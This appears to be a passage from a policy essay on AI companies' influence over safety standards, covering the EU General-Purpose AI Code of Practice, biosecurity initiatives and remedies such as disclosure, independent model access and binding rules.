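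In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (June 2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues reach a much more alarming conclusion, calling the extent of capture an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their method could not support such an estimate. They chose 25 of the articles from a collection about regulation and capture, while the other 75 were a sample of Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, so the result depends heavily on the choice of articles. Two researchers labelled each article separately. Before they discussed their differences, their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles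 and had nothing in common for 35.

The list of 27 mechanisms is still useful for knowing what to look for. One of them is a consortium that sets industry practices without involving others who have a stake in them. This is a clear risk for the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

Concern about the companies' influence may also be overstated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, and that many other groups, such as lawyers and healthcare providers, would try to influence an AI regulator for their own reasons. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also said little about shutting out competitors. But these points answer only Stigler's version of the charge, and companies can also gain from rules that are too weak.

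### The EU code of practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a better test of the companies' influence than any of these studies, because people outside the companies wrote it, the companies lobbied over successive drafts, and the final version covers biological risk. The code gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act, which is binding EU law. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

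Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission appointed 13 experts, who began work in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants. Nine led the drafting of the safety chapter. They describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, say that the companies had better access to these experts than anyone else. Their joint investigation from April 2025, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Model developers had their own workshops with the experts. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the groups' sources, did not receive the minutes. In the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit questions in advance, and other participants voted on which ones to raise.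 Civil society organisations got a separate workshop only after the third draft.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the companies' workshops as a way to give feedback, but Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers.

The best evidence of influence is a change in the third draft of the code, which made large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk for companies to consider. Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical wording, which shows that they coordinated. The change suggests that their request succeeded but doesn't prove it, because the experts drafting the code also had to work within the limits of the AI Act and may have had their own reasons. Dawn reported that EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the code.

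In the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) say that leading American companies also had exclusive access to a late version of the code. They explain that the companies had so much leverage over a document others were writing because some people in the EU had come to measure its success by how many large companies signed it. A company could therefore ask for changes by threatening not to sign. In February 2025, months before the text was final, Meta announced that it would not sign.

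The changes that Corporate Europe Observatory documented in detail concerned discrimination and copyright, not biology. A non-profit employee told the investigators that companies had also resisted outside evaluation and measures to reduce risk, but far less than they resisted the copyright rules.

The final code, published on 10 July 2025, is fairly demanding on biological risk. Every company following the safety chapter must assess four named risks, the first of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The definition covers both lower barriers for attackers and greater harm from an attack, the same two concerns as the AIxBio Global Forum's statement that month. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out what this entails.

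- The company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also say in advance, in general terms, what safeguards each tier would require.
- Independent outside evaluators must test the model as well as the company. There are exceptions if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that the company has already assessed, or if the company searches early and cannot find anyone qualified.
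- After release, the company must normally give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.
- Before release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risk acceptable.

The code leaves the central judgement with the company, which sets the tiers, chooses the evaluators and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The safety frameworks that companies had already written for themselves work in much the same way. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had worried that such frameworks would set the agenda for regulation, and the code is consistent with that worry. The drafters may also have started from these frameworks simply because they were the working examples available.

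The companies' influence is harder to see in the provisions on outside access. A company writing its own rules would be unlikely to promise its critics a version of the model with few safeguards and to limit how long it could delay the release of their findings.

Most leading developers accepted these terms anyway. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including every member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) except Meta. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but must demonstrate compliance another way.

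The code has two weaknesses as protection against biological misuse. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, which the drafters assumed would mean five to fifteen companies, and excludes specialised biological tools. The code's effectiveness also depends on whether the AI Office can check what the companies send. In July 2025 the drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

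The companies can still influence how the code works in practice. The signatories have set up a taskforce to help apply it consistently, although the AI Office chairs it.

### Who drafts, who pays, who must comply and who checks

The same four questions help compare the biosecurity initiatives. In the table, the payment column refers to the cost of running each initiative, except for the screening letter and the EU code, where it refers to the cost of complying.

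| | Who drafts | Who pays | Whom it binds | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI's working group on evaluation | NTI, Concordia AI and invited evaluators, with input from SecureBio | No funder named | Nobody | Nobody; the group will not audit or certify |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its staff and member companies, after consulting outside experts | Member companies | Nobody, apart from members' own agreement on sharing information | No outside body |
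| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Not announced | The UK government, with OpenAI and Anthropic contributing mostly credits and access | Nobody so far; the terms for suppliers are unpublished | Not announced |
| DNA screening letter | Two think tanks organised the letter; Congress would write the law | DNA suppliers and probably their customers | Sellers of synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines | Federal inspectors, under the Senate bill |
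| EU code, for comparison | Experts whom the European Commission appointed | AI developers | Developers that sign, though the AI Act also binds the others | The AI Office, with outside evaluators whom the companies choose |

None of the four biosecurity initiatives binds AI developers to much, so the charge that AI companies write the standards that bind them is wrong if taken literally. The companies have the most say in the FMF, but they can ignore its advice. The screening bill would impose duties on a different industry, and the UK lab is not a standards body.

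A more serious criticism is that the companies have taken part in much work that places few obligations on them. This is true, but it is unclear whether they caused it. NTI, for example, never had the power to bind anyone.

The EU code is the only example in the table where AI developers have accepted duties in a text that others drafted. A law backed the code, which gave the companies a reason to sign.

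### What the companies' defenders can reply

The companies' defenders can point out that outsiders often lack the necessary technical knowledge. Moritz von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. He thinks only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate some new risks. But he warns that public accountability suffers if companies become the only judges of what regulators need to know.

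Wei and colleagues likewise say that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. But a regulator can use a company's knowledge without giving the company a say in the decision.

Companies have also published or helped to fund findings that reflect badly on their own products, such as Anthropic's report on suspected biological misuse and the Virology Capabilities Test. A company that only wanted to hide the risks would have supported neither. But disclosure can also help a company. Anthropic's cases support its argument for trusted access, which it would run itself. Readers also cannot tell from a published finding how much the company left out.

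The most practical reply is that companies may ignore standards they had no part in writing. This is a serious problem for a body like NTI, which can only persuade, but much less of one for a government. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could have adopted the code without the companies' signatures, perhaps in a stricter form, and made it the official way to judge compliance. The companies would then have had to meet the law's requirements to sell in Europe.

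### Deciding in advance what should trigger action

President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement, on 6 October 2026. It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Raj Panjabi objects in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that the accord largely leaves the companies to decide what their safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

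Panjabi contrasts this with an alert in 2023, when H5N1 influenza infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. His team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found nothing unusual, and decided not to alert the president. If the virus had been spreading, the same rule would have made it hard to delay.

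He proposes watching for three developments in AI and biology, each with an action attached.

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. This calls for independent testing of models before release.
- Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for watermarks and tracing in biological design tools.
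- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. This calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of synthesis machines.

The principle is sound, but these pairs are looser than his influenza example. Independent testing can reveal that a novice has solved such a problem, so it has to come before the trigger. Watermarks also have to be in place before anyone can trace a sequence.

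A tighter rule might require a developer to restrict the relevant functions to vetted users if novices with its model complete a harmless substitute task at twice the rate of novices without it. Even this would be difficult to apply, because too few people finished the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues for it to detect a doubling reliably. The rule would also have to specify what happens when a study is inconclusive, which is when companies and their critics are most likely to disagree.

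The EU code partly limits companies' control over the standards that bind them. Companies must say in advance what safeguards each tier of risk would require, but they still define the tiers themselves.

### Remedies and how they would work

Publishing a group's members and funders would let outsiders look for conflicts of interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that readers of an influential policy paper could not see that some of its authors had ties to industry, and might have read it differently if they had known. NTI's published overview of its evaluation working group names neither the members nor a funder.

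Some secrecy may be necessary, but the INHR/CNAS dialogue, which also includes Chinese and American experts, has operated with less. It named its funder, Founders Pledge, and the organisations that endorsed its recommendations, but not the individuals who took part. NTI could do something similar, or at least publish how many participants come from companies, governments and universities.

However, disclosure does not change what happens in the meetings, and most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence.

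Readers could see more of the companies' influence if forums recorded dissent. The INHR/CNAS recommendations carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect every participant's views, but readers cannot tell who disagreed or about what. A group could record objections by sector without naming anyone. If several developers opposed a field in NTI's reporting template and the group then dropped it, readers would know, and the companies might have to defend their position in public. The record would still omit proposals that participants never made because they expected the companies to refuse.

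Giving seats to countries without frontier developers would mainly affect the agenda. These countries would suffer in a pandemic too, but they have no AI company to protect, so their experts may ask for different things. NTI's working group has participants from only four jurisdictions. This makes sense for a group of evaluators, but it leaves most of the world out of discussions of how to interpret the evaluators' results.

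When a country is invited to a forum matters as much as whether it gets a seat. One of Wei and colleagues' European interviewees thought the stage before anyone drafts a law could be the most important, because it determines how the issue is framed. A country that joins only to comment on a finished draft will have much less influence. It may also need money for travel and staff, and a seat would not give its scientists access to any model.

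Independent access to models would most directly address the companies' control of information. An evaluator who can test a version with few safeguards does not have to trust the developer's account of what the model can do. The EU code's provisions on access and publication are a good start, but companies choose the evaluators. A public body could choose them instead, with companies allowed to object only on security grounds. Those objections would sometimes be justified, because an attacker would also want a capable model without safeguards, so the number of evaluators would have to be small.

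Finally, public bodies could make voluntary standards compulsory. The DNA suppliers' 2009 code was weakly enforced, and the AI Office could avoid this problem with NTI's template by requiring developers to complete it in the reports they already submit. It could then follow up on any fields left blank.

This is the most powerful remedy and also the riskiest. One of Wei and colleagues' examples of capture is a company that helps write a private standard that regulators then adopt. The more likely a voluntary document is to become law, the more a company gains by weakening it early. A public body should therefore reopen the text before adopting it and ask for comments from people outside the original group. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that universities and civil society groups would supply plenty of evidence.

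Governments could also regulate their own meetings with the companies. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, a summary of the study by Birhane and colleagues, draws lessons from campaigns against the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries, including binding rules for contact between government and industry. Complete separation would not work for AI, because an unreleased model exists only on the developer's computers and health officials cannot buy and test it as they can cigarettes. It would be easier to require officials to publish minutes of meetings like the EU's workshops for model developers, with any hazardous details removed.
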